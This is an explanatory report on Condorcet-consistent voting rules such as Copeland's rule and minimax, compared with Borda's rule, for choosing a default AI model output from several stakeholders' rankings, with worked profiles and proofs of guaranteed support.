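# Choosing model outputs from stakeholders' rankings: Copeland, minimax and other Condorcet-consistent rules

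## Rankings, majority comparisons and majority cycles

Condorcet-consistent rules are methods for choosing one option from a set that several people have ranked. If some option would beat each of the others in a one-on-one majority vote, all of these rules choose it. If no such option exists, they can choose different options. The rules belong to social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, and most of the literature on them concerns elections. The same problem arises when several people or groups rank the answers an AI model could give to a prompt and the developer has to choose one. In this report, an *output* is a candidate answer, and a *stakeholder* is a person or group whose ranking counts.

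In the Middle Ages, Ramon Llull proposed deciding elections by majority votes between pairs of candidates. Two members of the French Academy of Sciences later returned to the subject. Jean-Charles de Borda presented a points system in 1770, and the Marquis de Condorcet argued for majority comparisons in a 1785 essay. Barnett (2021) notes in *The French Connection* that Condorcet, as the Academy's secretary, arranged for Borda's paper to be printed. Copeland's rule, named after the American mathematician Arthur Copeland, dates from 1951 and counts how many comparisons each option wins.

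### Conflict and noise

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Each of them ranked four candidate responses to prompts on which the ideal answer is a matter of opinion. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the criteria by which participants judged the answers. One prompt asked whether universal basic income would help the US economy. On average, participants rated giving arguments on both sides positively and taking a clear, one-sided stance negatively. Another prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several wives, in rural Senegal. Two criteria with positive ratings conflicted for this prompt. One was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and the other was to include the Islamic context that helps explain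 the practice. *CoVal* notes that in many cases no single answer could reasonably satisfy all the criteria.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of fitting models to human judgments, assumes that there is one true reward function and that people's stated preferences reflect it with some noise (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*). If that were so, more votes would resolve the disagreement. Condorcet proved a result of this kind, the jury theorem. If each juror is right with the same probability above one half, and the jurors err independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*).

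That fits a question of fact, such as whether a pilot scheme cited in an output took place, but not the choice between an answer that gives religious context and one that omits it. A survey ten times as large would measure the split over religious context more precisely but would not reduce it. OpenAI concedes that some of the disagreements reflect cultural divides and that no single default will satisfy everyone. Raters also misread and get tired, so any real set of rankings presumably contains both error and genuine disagreement. The difference matters because some arguments for particular rules hold only if there is a right answer to find.

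### Counting head to head

Suppose that 21 stakeholders rank four outputs for the basic-income prompt. Output A argues for one side. B is a long survey of pros and cons with evidence, C a short balanced summary, and D the same survey as B without the evidence. The outputs are invented, but the numbers come from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*:

| Stakeholders | Ranking, best to worst |
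|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

This is a *preference profile*: the full list of the stakeholders' rankings, with their weights if they have any. For two outputs x and y, let N(x, y) be the number of stakeholders who rank x above y. The *margin* of x over y is N(x, y) − N(y, x). It is positive if more stakeholders prefer x and negative if more prefer y. The head-to-head counts for the example are as follows, each cell giving the number who prefer the output on the left to the output at the top:

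| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **B** | 13 | – | 10 | 21 |
| **C** | 13 | 11 | – | 14 |
| **D** | 13 | 0 | 7 | – |

C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, so its margins are 5, 1 and 7. An output with a positive margin over every other output is the *Condorcet winner*, and there can be at most one. C is the Condorcet winner although only six stakeholders rank it first, against eight for A and seven for B. A count of first choices would select A, which 13 of the 21 rank last. Borda criticized the elections of his time for the same reason in *On elections by ballot*. In his example, two strong candidates split 13 votes and lose to a weaker third.

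### The case for the Condorcet winner and the case for Borda's rule

The main argument for choosing the Condorcet winner is stability. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) write in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* that any other choice could be overturned by a majority who all prefer the same alternative. If the developer made B the default, 11 of the 21 stakeholders could agree to replace it with C. If C were the default, eight would prefer A, ten would prefer B and seven would prefer D, so no majority could agree on a replacement.

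The rule also extends what almost everyone accepts for two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to added support. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) gives the proof for an odd number of voters. If a rule chose the minority's option once, equal treatment would require it to do so at every split of the same size, so an option could win with a minority and then lose after gaining enough supporters to have a majority. May's theorem does not show that an option that wins every pairwise comparison should also win a contest among more than two options, and Borda did not take that further step.

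Condorcet himself argued that if voters are trying to identify the best option and sometimes err, the option that beats all others is the most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, found that this is not strictly true and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate. The case for the Condorcet winner is therefore strongest where stakeholders really are in conflict, because the stability argument doesn't assume there is a right answer.

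The *Borda rule* gives an output one point each time a stakeholder ranks it above another output, and chooses the output with the most points. With four outputs, a first place earns three points and a last place none. In the example, A gets 24 points, B 44, C 38 and D 20, so the rule chooses B even though C is the Condorcet winner. There are some reasons to prefer B. C beats B by only one stakeholder, while all 21 stakeholders prefer B to D and only 14 prefer C to D. B is also acceptable to more stakeholders, since 16 place it first or second, against 11 for C.

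Borda proved that an output's points total can also be computed from the head-to-head counts. In one stakeholder's ranking, the number of outputs below x is the number of comparisons x wins with that stakeholder, so x's total is the sum of its row in the table. For B, this is 13 + 10 + 21 = 44. Ordering outputs by the sum of their margins gives the same ranking. Brandt and colleagues observe that a Condorcet winner therefore always scores above the average, because its margins are all positive, but it need not come first.

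Averaging people's ranks is also equivalent to the Borda rule if everyone ranks every output. Hitzig and colleagues built a crowd ranking this way when they tested their criteria on new outputs. Researchers can easily treat averaging as bookkeeping and not notice that it takes a side in a roughly 250-year-old dispute over how to combine rankings.

A common objection to the Condorcet winner is that it ignores how strongly people feel, so eleven stakeholders who barely care can outvote ten who care a great deal. The objection is sound, but it also applies to Borda's rule, because rankings don't record strength of preference. Borda assumed that if an elector ranks A, B, C, the two gaps should count the same, because there is no reason to think that B is nearer to A than to C. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, describe a property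 of any rule that relies only on margins. If two stakeholders both rank x directly above y, swapping x and y has the same effect whichever stakeholder does it, and whether the pair is at the top or the bottom of the ranking. A designer who knew that the gap between first and second place was usually larger than the gap between second and third would have a reason to reject this property. Without such knowledge, they argue, fairness is a reason to accept it.

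B's lead in the example is also awkward because it depends on D, a version of B that every stakeholder ranks lower. Without D, the Borda totals are 16 for A, 23 for B and 24 for C, so C would win. Whether to choose the Condorcet winner or the Borda winner is still disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Mathias Risse and Steven Brams among those who would elect the Condorcet winner, and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett among those who side with Borda.

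### When majorities go round in a circle

The larger difficulty for Condorcet's approach is that there may be no Condorcet winner. Three stakeholders and three outputs are enough:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | x | y | z |
| Stakeholder 2 | y | z | x |
| Stakeholder 3 | z | x | y |

Stakeholders 1 and 3 prefer x to y, stakeholders 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and stakeholders 2 and 3 prefer z to x, which forms a *majority cycle*. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined. Whichever output the developer chooses, two of the three stakeholders prefer the same alternative to it, so the stability argument gives no guidance. A larger sample doesn't help if opinion really divides in this way. With a thousand people behind each ranking, every majority is still two thirds.

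Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majorities never cycle if the outputs lie on a line, say from most cautious to most permissive, and each stakeholder has a favourite output and likes others less the further they lie from it on either side. He also proved that, with an odd number of stakeholders, the median stakeholder's favourite is then the Condorcet winner. Outputs that differ in stance, tone and length may not fit on such a line.

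A *Condorcet-consistent* rule always chooses the Condorcet winner when one exists. A complete rule must also specify what to choose when a cycle leaves no Condorcet winner. For three options, Condorcet proposed dropping the majority with the least support and following the other two. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which Condorcet's method, the Borda rule and instant runoff each select a different option. Four voters rank the options x, y, z; four rank them x, z, y; nine y, z, x; four z, x, y; and two z, y, x. Here x beats y by 12 to 11, y beats z by 13 to 10, and z beats x by 15 to 8. Condorcet's method drops the narrow majority for x over y and selects y. The Borda rule selects z, with 25 points to 24 for y and 20 for x. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, removes z and then selects x.

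Condorcet's instructions are too vague to follow when there are four or more options, so later writers have devised dozens of Condorcet-consistent rules. Copeland's rule chooses the output that wins the most comparisons, and minimax chooses the output whose worst defeat is smallest.

Copeland's rule and minimax use different amounts of information, and they fall into different classes in a scheme that Peter Fishburn published in 1977. A C1 rule uses only the winner of each comparison, while a C2 rule also uses the head-to-head counts. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) lists Copeland's rule as C1. Minimax is C2, and so is Borda's rule, even though Borda's rule is not Condorcet-consistent. Instant runoff and the count of first choices belong to neither class because they need information that the table of comparisons does not contain. Fishburn kept the classes separate, but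 Ding and colleagues follow the now common practice of treating C1 rules as a special case of C2.

A C1 rule ignores how large each majority is. In the 23-voter example, each option wins one comparison and loses one, as in the cycle of three stakeholders, so a C1 rule that treats all options alike has to declare a three-way tie. A C2 rule can also consider the margins of defeat, which are one vote for y and seven for x. In the earlier example, a C1 rule likewise treats C's 11–10 win over B the same as B's 21–0 win over D.

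### Faults that no rule escapes

Condorcet-consistent rules can give undesirable results when the set of stakeholders changes. H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick showed in 1978 that every such rule violates reinforcement, the condition that if two separate panels each choose x, the combined panel must also choose x. Brandt and colleagues showed that with three options, this violation becomes unavoidable at eight voters. Hervé Moulin showed in 1988 that with four or more options, every Condorcet-consistent rule is also subject to the no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a better result by not voting.

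Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem establishes a more general limit. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible profile into a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank each pair solely by how people rank that pair (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*), unless a single person dictates the result. Simple majority comparison can produce cycles, so it doesn't always give a consistent ranking. Borda's rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

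In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, changing one person's ranking is enough to produce this failure. Fifteen people rank x, y, z and w. Six rank them x, z, w, y, eight rank them z, x, y, w, and one ranks them y, x, z, w. The Borda rule selects z by 37 points to 36 for x. If the last person instead submits x, y, w, z, then x wins by 37 to 36, although nobody has changed the order in which they rank x and z, and z is the Condorcet winner both times. That person prefers x to z and so has a motive to submit the second ranking even if the first is sincere. Copeland's rule and minimax would select z in both cases, but they too violate independence because, when majorities cycle, whether x or y wins can depend on where people rank z.

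## How Copeland and minimax choose, and where they part

Copeland's rule and minimax can choose different outputs when there is no Condorcet winner, and how they differ depends on the number of outputs.

### Copeland's rule

The *Copeland score* of an output x is

C(x) = (number of outputs that x beats) − (number of outputs that beat x),

and the rule chooses the output with the highest score. If no comparison ends in a tie, counting wins alone gives the same result, because all outputs take part in the same number of comparisons. A Condorcet winner among m outputs scores m − 1. Every other output has lost at least once and scores less.

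A tied comparison, which can occur when the number of stakeholders is even, leaves both scores unchanged. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, notes that the rule chooses the same outputs if a win earns one point, a tie half a point and a loss nothing. Llull's method gives a full point for a tie, which can change the result. If x beats y and z ties with both, the Copeland scores are 1 for x, 0 for z and −1 for y, so x wins. Under Llull's scoring, x and z share first place with two points each, as Brandt and colleagues show in their catalogue of three-candidate cases.

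### Minimax

Recall that N(y, x) is the number of stakeholders who rank y above x. The *largest opposition* to x is the greatest of these numbers:

O(x) = max N(y, x), taken over all outputs y other than x.

Minimax chooses the output with the smallest O(x), the largest opposition x faces from any single alternative. If x is the Condorcet winner, fewer than half of the stakeholders prefer any particular alternative to it. Every other output has a larger O because more than half of the stakeholders prefer x to it, so minimax chooses x.

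Minimax has several names. Duncan Black described it in 1958 without recommending it, and Simpson (1969) and Kramer (1977) proposed it independently, so many writers call it the Simpson–Kramer rule. *Choosing from a weighted tournament* (De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon, 2000) reports that Kramer also showed that two parties competing in a series of elections are drawn towards the platforms the rule selects. The name *maximin* comes from describing the rule as choosing the output whose worst margin is highest. With n stakeholders who all rank every output, N(y, x) is half the sum of n and the margin of y over x, so both descriptions select the same output.

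They can select different outputs if some stakeholders rank only their favourites. Holliday treats the outputs a voter leaves out as tied at the bottom of that voter's ranking. A comparison can then end 35–30 even though a hundred people took part, and there are three ways to measure how badly an output does in it:

- *Margins* uses the difference between the two sides.
- *Winning votes* uses the number of stakeholders on the winning side, and counts only comparisons that the output loses.
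- *Pairwise opposition* uses N(y, x) whether or not the output loses to y.

Suppose that one output's worst loss is 50–49 and another's is 35–30. Margins favours the first, which lost by one vote, and winning votes favours the second, because only 35 people voted against it. Pairwise opposition has a more serious problem, which a small invented profile shows:

| Stakeholders | Ranking |
|---|---|
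| 4 | x, y, z |
| 3 | y, z, x |
| 2 | x and y tied, then z |
| 2 | z, then x and y tied |

Here x beats y by 4–3 and z by 6–5, so x is the Condorcet winner. But five stakeholders prefer z to x, and at most four prefer any given output to y, so pairwise opposition chooses y. With incomplete rankings, the formula for O(x) no longer gives a Condorcet-consistent rule, and a developer who wants one has to use margins or winning votes.

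### The same names in machine learning

In machine learning, *minimax winner* often means a probability distribution over outputs and not a single output. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the term in this way for a training method in which a model competes against itself. Imagine a game in which two players each name an output, and the first player receives the margin of their output over the other player's. Writing m(x, y) for the margin of x over y, the two ideas are:

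- minimax rule: choose the output x that maximizes the minimum over y of m(x, y);
- minimax winner in machine learning: choose the probabilities p(x) that maximize the minimum over y of Σ p(x) m(x, y).

Because the game is symmetric, some distribution always guarantees an average margin of at least zero. A single output can guarantee this only if no other output beats it. Swamy and colleagues, *REBEL* (2024) and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) nevertheless cite Simpson and Kramer for the distribution, which makes it easy to confuse with the single output that minimax chooses. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) calls the distribution a *von Neumann winner* and notes that social choice theorists had studied it under the name *maximal lotteries*, which is the least ambiguous of these names.

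The name Copeland can mislead too. Swamy and colleagues describe the *Copeland winner* as the option that beats the most others, but their formula adds up an option's preference values against all the others. If each value is 1, 0 or −1, the sum is wins minus losses, which is the Copeland score. If the values are majority margins, the formula gives the Borda rule instead.

### Three and four outputs

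From here on, we assume that everyone ranks every output and that no comparison ends in a tie. With two outputs, both rules are the same as majority rule. With three outputs and no Condorcet winner, Copeland's rule ties all three, while minimax chooses the one with the narrowest loss, unless two or more tie for narrowest. Minimax therefore agrees with Condorcet's own method for three options and selects y in the 23-voter example.

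The case for minimax is strong in this situation. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) adds conditions to the ones May used to characterize majority rule, and shows that with three options only minimax meets them all, apart from differences in tie-breaking. Brandt and colleagues reach a similar result by studying the no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a better outcome by not voting. Among Condorcet-consistent rules whose outcome stays the same when every voter is duplicated, the only ones that avoid the paradox with three options are those that always choose from among the minimax winners.

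With four outputs there are six comparisons and therefore six wins to share out. This can happen in only four ways:

| Wins of the four outputs | Condorcet winner? | Copeland's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | yes | the Condorcet winner |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | yes | the Condorcet winner |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | no | three-way tie |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | no | two-way tie |

When there are four outputs and no Condorcet winner, no output has three wins. If only one output had two, the others could have at most one each, for a total of five, but the six pairwise contests produce six wins. So at least two outputs share the highest Copeland score. With four outputs, Copeland's rule therefore either picks the Condorcet winner or needs a tie-breaker.

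Minimax need not choose any of the outputs that tie under Copeland's rule. Holliday describes a case in which one candidate has a single loss, by a margin of 6, and another has two losses, by margins of 4 and 2. Copeland's rule favours the first and minimax the second. This can happen only in the last row of the table, which is the only row without a Condorcet winner where one output has exactly one loss and another has exactly two.

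### Five outputs: a clear disagreement

Five outputs make ten comparisons, and Copeland's rule can now choose a single output that is not the Condorcet winner. That output must have three wins, and the other four must share the remaining seven with no more than two each. The only possible pattern is 3, 2, 2, 2, 1. The following profile of 101 stakeholders produces it:

| Stakeholders | Ranking, best to worst |
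|---|---|
| 50 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 49 | D, E, A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, D, E, A |

Its head-to-head counts, laid out as before, are:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Wins | Largest opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 99 | 99 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 51 |
| **B** | 2 | – | 101 | 52 | 52 | 3 | 99 |
| **C** | 2 | 0 | – | 52 | 52 | 2 | 101 |
| **D** | 51 | 49 | 49 | – | 101 | 2 | 52 |
| **E** | 51 | 49 | 49 | 0 | – | 1 | 101 |

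Copeland's rule chooses B, which beats C, D and E and loses only to A. But 99 of the 101 stakeholders prefer A to B. Minimax chooses A, which loses to D and to E by 51–50. D is a close second, since at most 52 stakeholders prefer any one other output to D.

B's three wins don't show broad support. B beats C because everyone ranks C immediately below B, as they might if C were a slightly worse near-duplicate. B beats D and E by only 52–49, and both wins depend on the two stakeholders who rank B first. A would have been the Condorcet winner if those two had shared the largest group's ranking, and D would have been if they had joined the group of 49. Copeland's rule gives each of these narrow or uninformative wins the same weight as the 99–2 defeat.

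A also has the largest sum of margins, at 192 against 96 for D and 10 for B. The Borda rule would therefore choose A, and so would the formula that Swamy and colleagues use to define the "Copeland winner", although Copeland's own rule would not.

### An output that loses to all the others

Minimax can also make a choice that looks perverse. Consider 15 stakeholders and four outputs:

| Stakeholders | Ranking, best to worst |
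|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c, d |
| 3 | b, c, a, d |
| 3 | c, a, b, d |
| 2 | d, a, b, c |
| 2 | d, b, c, a |
| 2 | d, c, a, b |

The head-to-head counts are:

| | a | b | c | d | Wins | Largest opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 10 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| **b** | 5 | – | 10 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| **c** | 10 | 5 | – | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| **d** | 6 | 6 | 6 | – | 0 | 9 |

Outputs a, b and c form a cycle in which each loses once by 10–5. Output d loses to all three by 9–6. Minimax chooses d because its worst defeat is the narrowest, even though nine of the 15 stakeholders rank it last. Copeland's rule ties a, b and c.

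Output d is a *Condorcet loser*, meaning that it loses to every other output. The *Smith set* is the smallest non-empty set of outputs each of which beats every output outside the set. Here it consists of a, b and c. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that output. In the 101-stakeholder profile the Smith set contains all five outputs, so Copeland and minimax disagreed there even though both chose from within it.

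Copeland's rule always chooses an output from the Smith set. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein prove this in *The Computational Complexity of Choice Sets* by comparing an output x outside the set with an output s inside it. Every member of the set beats x, so x can beat only other outputs outside the set. Output s beats all of those and x as well, so it has at least one more win. Only other members of the set can beat s, while all of them and s itself beat x, so s has at least one fewer loss. Its Copeland score is therefore at least two higher. The proof also holds when some comparisons are tied.

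Minimax does not guarantee a choice from the Smith set because it does not take into account how many outputs beat the one it chooses. It chooses an output outside the set when some outside output's worst defeat is narrower than the worst defeat of every output inside. The two meanings of "minimax" also give different results in this profile. The minimax rule chooses d, while the maximal lottery gives a, b and c a probability of one third each and never selects d.

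There is some case for choosing d. Six stakeholders rank it first, against three for each of the others, and no alternative is preferred to it by as many as ten. Still, the other nine of the 15 stakeholders rank d last, so they would be better off with any other output, even one drawn at random. It would be hard to explain to them why d should be the default.

### How the rules' choices overlap

Social choice theorists have compared many Condorcet-consistent rules in this way. Because a rule can produce a tie, they treat its result as a set of winners and ask how two rules' sets are related. One set may always contain the other, the two may always share at least one option, or they may have none in common for some profiles. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1995), in *Condorcet choice correspondences*, compared rules that use only the winner of each pairwise comparison. De Donder and colleagues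 extended the work to rules that also use the size of each majority. Minimax was something of an outlier, since only two of the ten other rules in their comparison always share at least one winner with it. It can have no winner in common with the Borda rule, or with the top cycle, which is the Smith set when no pairwise comparison is tied.

One of their examples has five options. Option e loses to each of the other four by a margin of one, and each of those four loses to some option by at least three, so minimax chooses e. The Borda rule chooses c, and so does John Kemeny's rule, which finds the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. Copeland's rule ties c with d. The example specifies only margins, but because they are all odd, a theorem that Debord proved in 1987 guarantees that some set of voters would produce them.

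The two rules also differ in whether they can choose a covered output. An output x *covers* y if x beats y and also beats everything that y beats. A covered output has fewer wins than the output that covers it, so Copeland's rule never chooses it. Minimax can, and in the 15-stakeholder profile it chooses d, which a, b and c all cover. Under a stricter version of covering that takes margins into account, x must beat y and do at least as well as y against every other output. De Donder and colleagues show that at least one minimax winner is always uncovered in this stricter sense. In the profile, a does not cover d in this sense because a loses to c by five, while d loses to c by three. The same holds for b, which does worse than d against a, and for c, which does worse than d against b.

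Holliday uses a related condition, which excludes an option if another option beats it and also beats every option it beats by at least as large a margin. Copeland's rule satisfies this condition, but minimax does not. Holliday calls it probably the least compelling of his requirements, because an excluded option may still have only small losses. He also criticizes Copeland's rule because it can produce a tie even when no two margins are equal and the margins would have been enough to pick a winner.

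### Two ways of being close to a Condorcet winner

If there is no Condorcet winner, a natural fallback is to choose the output that comes closest to being one. Copeland and minimax both do this, but they measure closeness differently.

Klamler (2005), in *The Copeland rule and Condorcet’s principle*, counts the changes to pairwise results needed to make an output the Condorcet winner. Reversing a loss counts as two changes and turning a tie into a win counts as one, so an output with L losses and T ties is at a distance of 2L + T. If it has W wins among m outputs, then W + T + L = m − 1, and the distance equals (m − 1) − (W − L), where W − L is the Copeland score. Ranking outputs by Copeland score is therefore the same as ranking them by how close they are to being the Condorcet winner by this measure.

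Minimax counts people. Suppose that new stakeholders join and all rank x first. Each of them raises every margin of x by one, so x becomes the Condorcet winner once their number exceeds its largest margin of defeat. The output that needs the fewest newcomers is the minimax winner. Holliday credits Young with this observation in 1977, and Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, in *On Distance Rationalizability of Some Voting Rules*, later put it in a general framework. For the two profiles, the measures give:

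| Output | Losses to reverse | Stakeholders to add |
|---|---|---|
| A (101 stakeholders) | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 98 |
| C | 2 | 102 |
| D | 2 | 4 |
| E | 3 | 102 |
| a, b or c (15 stakeholders) | 1 | 6 |
| d | 3 | 4 |

The best defence of Copeland's rule is that it minimizes the number of alternatives that a majority prefers to the chosen one. Only A has a majority over B, while both D and E have majorities over A. If a bare majority is enough to replace the default, 51 votes are as effective as 99. The argument is weaker if objectors choose their alternative carefully, because they need only one that wins, and everyone dissatisfied with B would propose A.

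The best defence of minimax is that the output it chooses needs the fewest additional supporters to become the Condorcet winner. Darlington (2016), in *Minimax Is the Best Electoral System After All*, gives an example with 605 voters and the same six rankings as in the 15-stakeholder profile. Five of the rankings have 101 voters each and the sixth has 100. The voters are villagers electing a mayor. Three candidates each back a different site for a park, and the fourth, D, wants more study. D loses to each of the others by a single vote, while each of the others loses once by more than 200. Two more voters who ranked D first would make D the Condorcet winner, and any other candidate would need over 200. Minimax therefore elects D, but Copeland's rule and 17 other well-known methods do not.

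Here the choice of a Condorcet loser looks much more reasonable than it did with 15 stakeholders, because D's defeats are so narrow that one voter could reverse them all. The two profiles have the same pattern of wins and losses, so Copeland's rule gives the same result for both. Minimax also has the same winner in both, D, though 60 per cent of stakeholders oppose D in one case and barely half in the other.

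Darlington also argues that many cycles are accidents of sampling, carelessness or misinformation. In that case the wider population would have a true Condorcet winner, probably the option that needs the smallest change to the votes to become one. He finds it plausible that carelessness and misinformation are the most common cause but says he has no evidence for this. The argument applies to a panel that represents a larger public, and much less to one that includes every party to the dispute. De Donder and colleagues report a related result for questions with a right answer. The option most likely to be best is the minimax winner if voters judge each pair correctly with a probability close enough to one, and the Borda winner if that probability is only just above one half. In 2017 Andrew Myers made minimax the default on his online voting service at Cornell, citing Darlington's paper as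 his main reason.

Other measures of closeness are also reasonable. Elkind and colleagues show that counting the voters who must be removed, instead of added, gives a different rule, called Young's rule. Counting the voters who must be replaced gives yet another, which earlier writers had mistaken for Young's. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, counted how many times neighbouring options in people's rankings would have to be swapped. Holliday therefore looks for a condition that people with different ideas of closeness could accept. The condition is that an option should not win outright if improving all its margins by n would not make it the Condorcet winner, but improving just one of another option's margins by n would make that other option the Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule and minimax both meet this condition. It does not settle the choice between A and B, or between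 a and d, because in each pair the output with fewer losses has the larger loss.

Holliday's own proposal chooses the option with the most wins, as Copeland does, and breaks ties by choosing the tied option with the smallest loss. With four options and no tied head-to-head contests, every Copeland winner has at most one loss, so "smallest loss" is unambiguous. With five, every option can have two wins and two losses, so the rule must specify whether to compare their smallest losses or their worst. Holliday prefers the smallest because reversing that loss would give the option the most wins outright, and because the rule is easier to explain to voters. The rule excludes a Condorcet loser such as d, but a, b and c remain tied because they all lose by 10–5. It still chooses B despite the 99 stakeholders who prefer A to B, because B has the most wins.

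## How many stakeholders can prefer another output to the chosen one

In the 101-stakeholder profile, Copeland's rule chooses B even though 99 stakeholders prefer A. One example cannot tell us whether the rule could do worse, or whether other rules are safer. For that we need a bound that holds for every possible profile. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, define a suitable quantity, which they write as κ:

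κ = min N(x, y) / n, taken over all profiles with m outputs, where x is the output the rule chooses, y is any other output and n is the number of stakeholders.

A rule's *guaranteed support*, κ, is the minimum share of people who prefer its chosen output to any given rival, whatever rankings they submit. If κ is 20 per cent, at least a fifth of people prefer the chosen output to each rival, though not necessarily the same fifth each time. Everyone else prefers the rival, so the largest opposition to the chosen output is at most 1 − κ, or 80 per cent.

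### Minimax guarantees a share of 1/m

With m outputs, minimax has a guaranteed support of exactly 1/m. Flanigan and colleagues prove this by contradiction, starting from the assumption that for every output, more than (m − 1)/m of the stakeholders prefer the same other output to it.

1. Start with any output x₁. Let x₂ be an output that more than (m − 1)/m of the stakeholders prefer to x₁, let x₃ be one that as large a share prefer to x₂, and so on.
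2. There are only m outputs, so the sequence must eventually return to one it has already passed. This closes a loop of L different outputs, where L is at most m.
3. Fewer than n/m stakeholders disagree with any single step of the loop. Fewer than L × n/m therefore disagree with at least one step. That is at most n, so at least one stakeholder agrees with every step.
4. This stakeholder would have to prefer each output in the loop to the one before it, all the way round, and so prefer an output to itself. No ranking allows that.

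So there is always an output whose largest opposition is at most (m − 1)/m, and minimax chooses the output with the smallest.

With m outputs, no rule can guarantee that fewer than (m − 1)/m of the stakeholders will prefer some particular other output to the chosen one. Suppose the stakeholders form m equal groups. The first group ranks the outputs 1, 2, …, m, the second ranks them 2, 3, …, m, 1, and each later group moves the previous group's first output to the end. Every group except the one that ranks a given output first prefers the output numbered just before it (or output m, in the case of output 1). So whichever output a rule chooses, 80 per cent of the stakeholders prefer the same other output when there are five outputs, and 95 per cent do when there are twenty. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) gives an example of this kind in which every candidate has a rival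 that all voters except one prefer.

Adding outputs does not by itself raise the opposition that the minimax choice may face. The proof shows that every loop of L outputs contains one whose opposition from its successor is at most (L − 1)/L. If following the worst defeats leads into a loop of three, the minimax choice has an opposition of at most two thirds, even if there are a hundred outputs. In the 15-stakeholder profile, a, b and c form such a loop, and each has an opposition of exactly ten out of 15.

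Flanigan and colleagues show that the Borda rule and the count of first choices also guarantee that at least 1/m of the stakeholders prefer the winner to any given alternative. Under the count of first choices, the winner is ranked first by at least 1/m of the stakeholders. For the Borda rule, suppose that a share s of the stakeholders prefers the winner to some output y. The winner gains at most m − 1 points on y from each of them and loses at least one point to y from each of the others. Because the winner's total is at least as high as y's, s(m − 1) ≥ 1 − s, so s ≥ 1/m.

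Unlike these two rules, minimax minimises the opposition to its choice in every profile, not only in the worst case. If there is a Condorcet winner, the opposition to minimax's choice is always below one half. The Borda rule has no such limit. Suppose that 79 of 100 stakeholders rank y first and x second out of five outputs, while the other 21 rank x first and y last. Then x gets 321 points and y gets 316, so the Borda rule chooses x although 79 per cent of stakeholders rank y first.

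### Copeland's rule guarantees nothing

The 101-stakeholder profile belongs to a family with the same pattern of wins. Let k be any whole number from 2 upwards:

| Stakeholders | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| k | A, B, C, D, E |
| k − 1 | D, E, A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, D, E, A |

The wins are the same for every k, so Copeland's rule always chooses B, but 2k − 1 of the 2k + 1 stakeholders prefer A to B. That share is 60 per cent when k is 2, 98 per cent when k is 50 and 99.8 per cent when k is 500. It tends to 100 per cent as k grows, so Copeland's rule has no positive guaranteed support even with only five outputs.

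If the groups have k, k and 1 members instead, B still has three wins, but only one stakeholder prefers B to A. Copeland's rule cannot do worse, because it never chooses B when everyone prefers A. If everyone preferred A to B, anyone who ranked B above a third output would also rank A above that output. A would then beat B and every output that B beats, so A would have the higher score.

With fewer than five outputs, Copeland's rule avoids the problem if it breaks ties in favour of the output with the smallest loss, as Holliday proposes. With three outputs and no Condorcet winner, this gives the minimax choice, and the opposition is at most two thirds. With four outputs, the harder case is a tie between p and q, each with two wins and one loss. If p beats q and loses to r, then q must beat r, because q's only loss is to p. No stakeholder can prefer p to q, q to r and r to p, so the three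 counts add up to at most 2n. More than n/2 stakeholders prefer q to r, which leaves less than 3n/2 for the other two counts. The smaller of those is the opposition to the chosen output, and it must be below three quarters of n. With five outputs, B can win outright, in which case the tie-breaker does not apply.

### Beating every rival in two steps

Copeland's rule offers a different assurance, because it always chooses from the *uncovered set*, which contains the outputs that no other output covers. Flanigan and colleagues rely on Hervé Moulin's 1986 result that an uncovered output x beats every other output y either directly or through one intermediate output z, where x beats z and z beats y. This holds because if y beats x but does not cover it, x must beat some z that y does not beat, and with no ties z beats y.

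The developer can use this to answer the 99 stakeholders who prefer A to B. If the developer switched to A, a majority of 51 would prefer D, and if the developer then switched to D, a majority of 52 would prefer B, so the developer could end up back at B.

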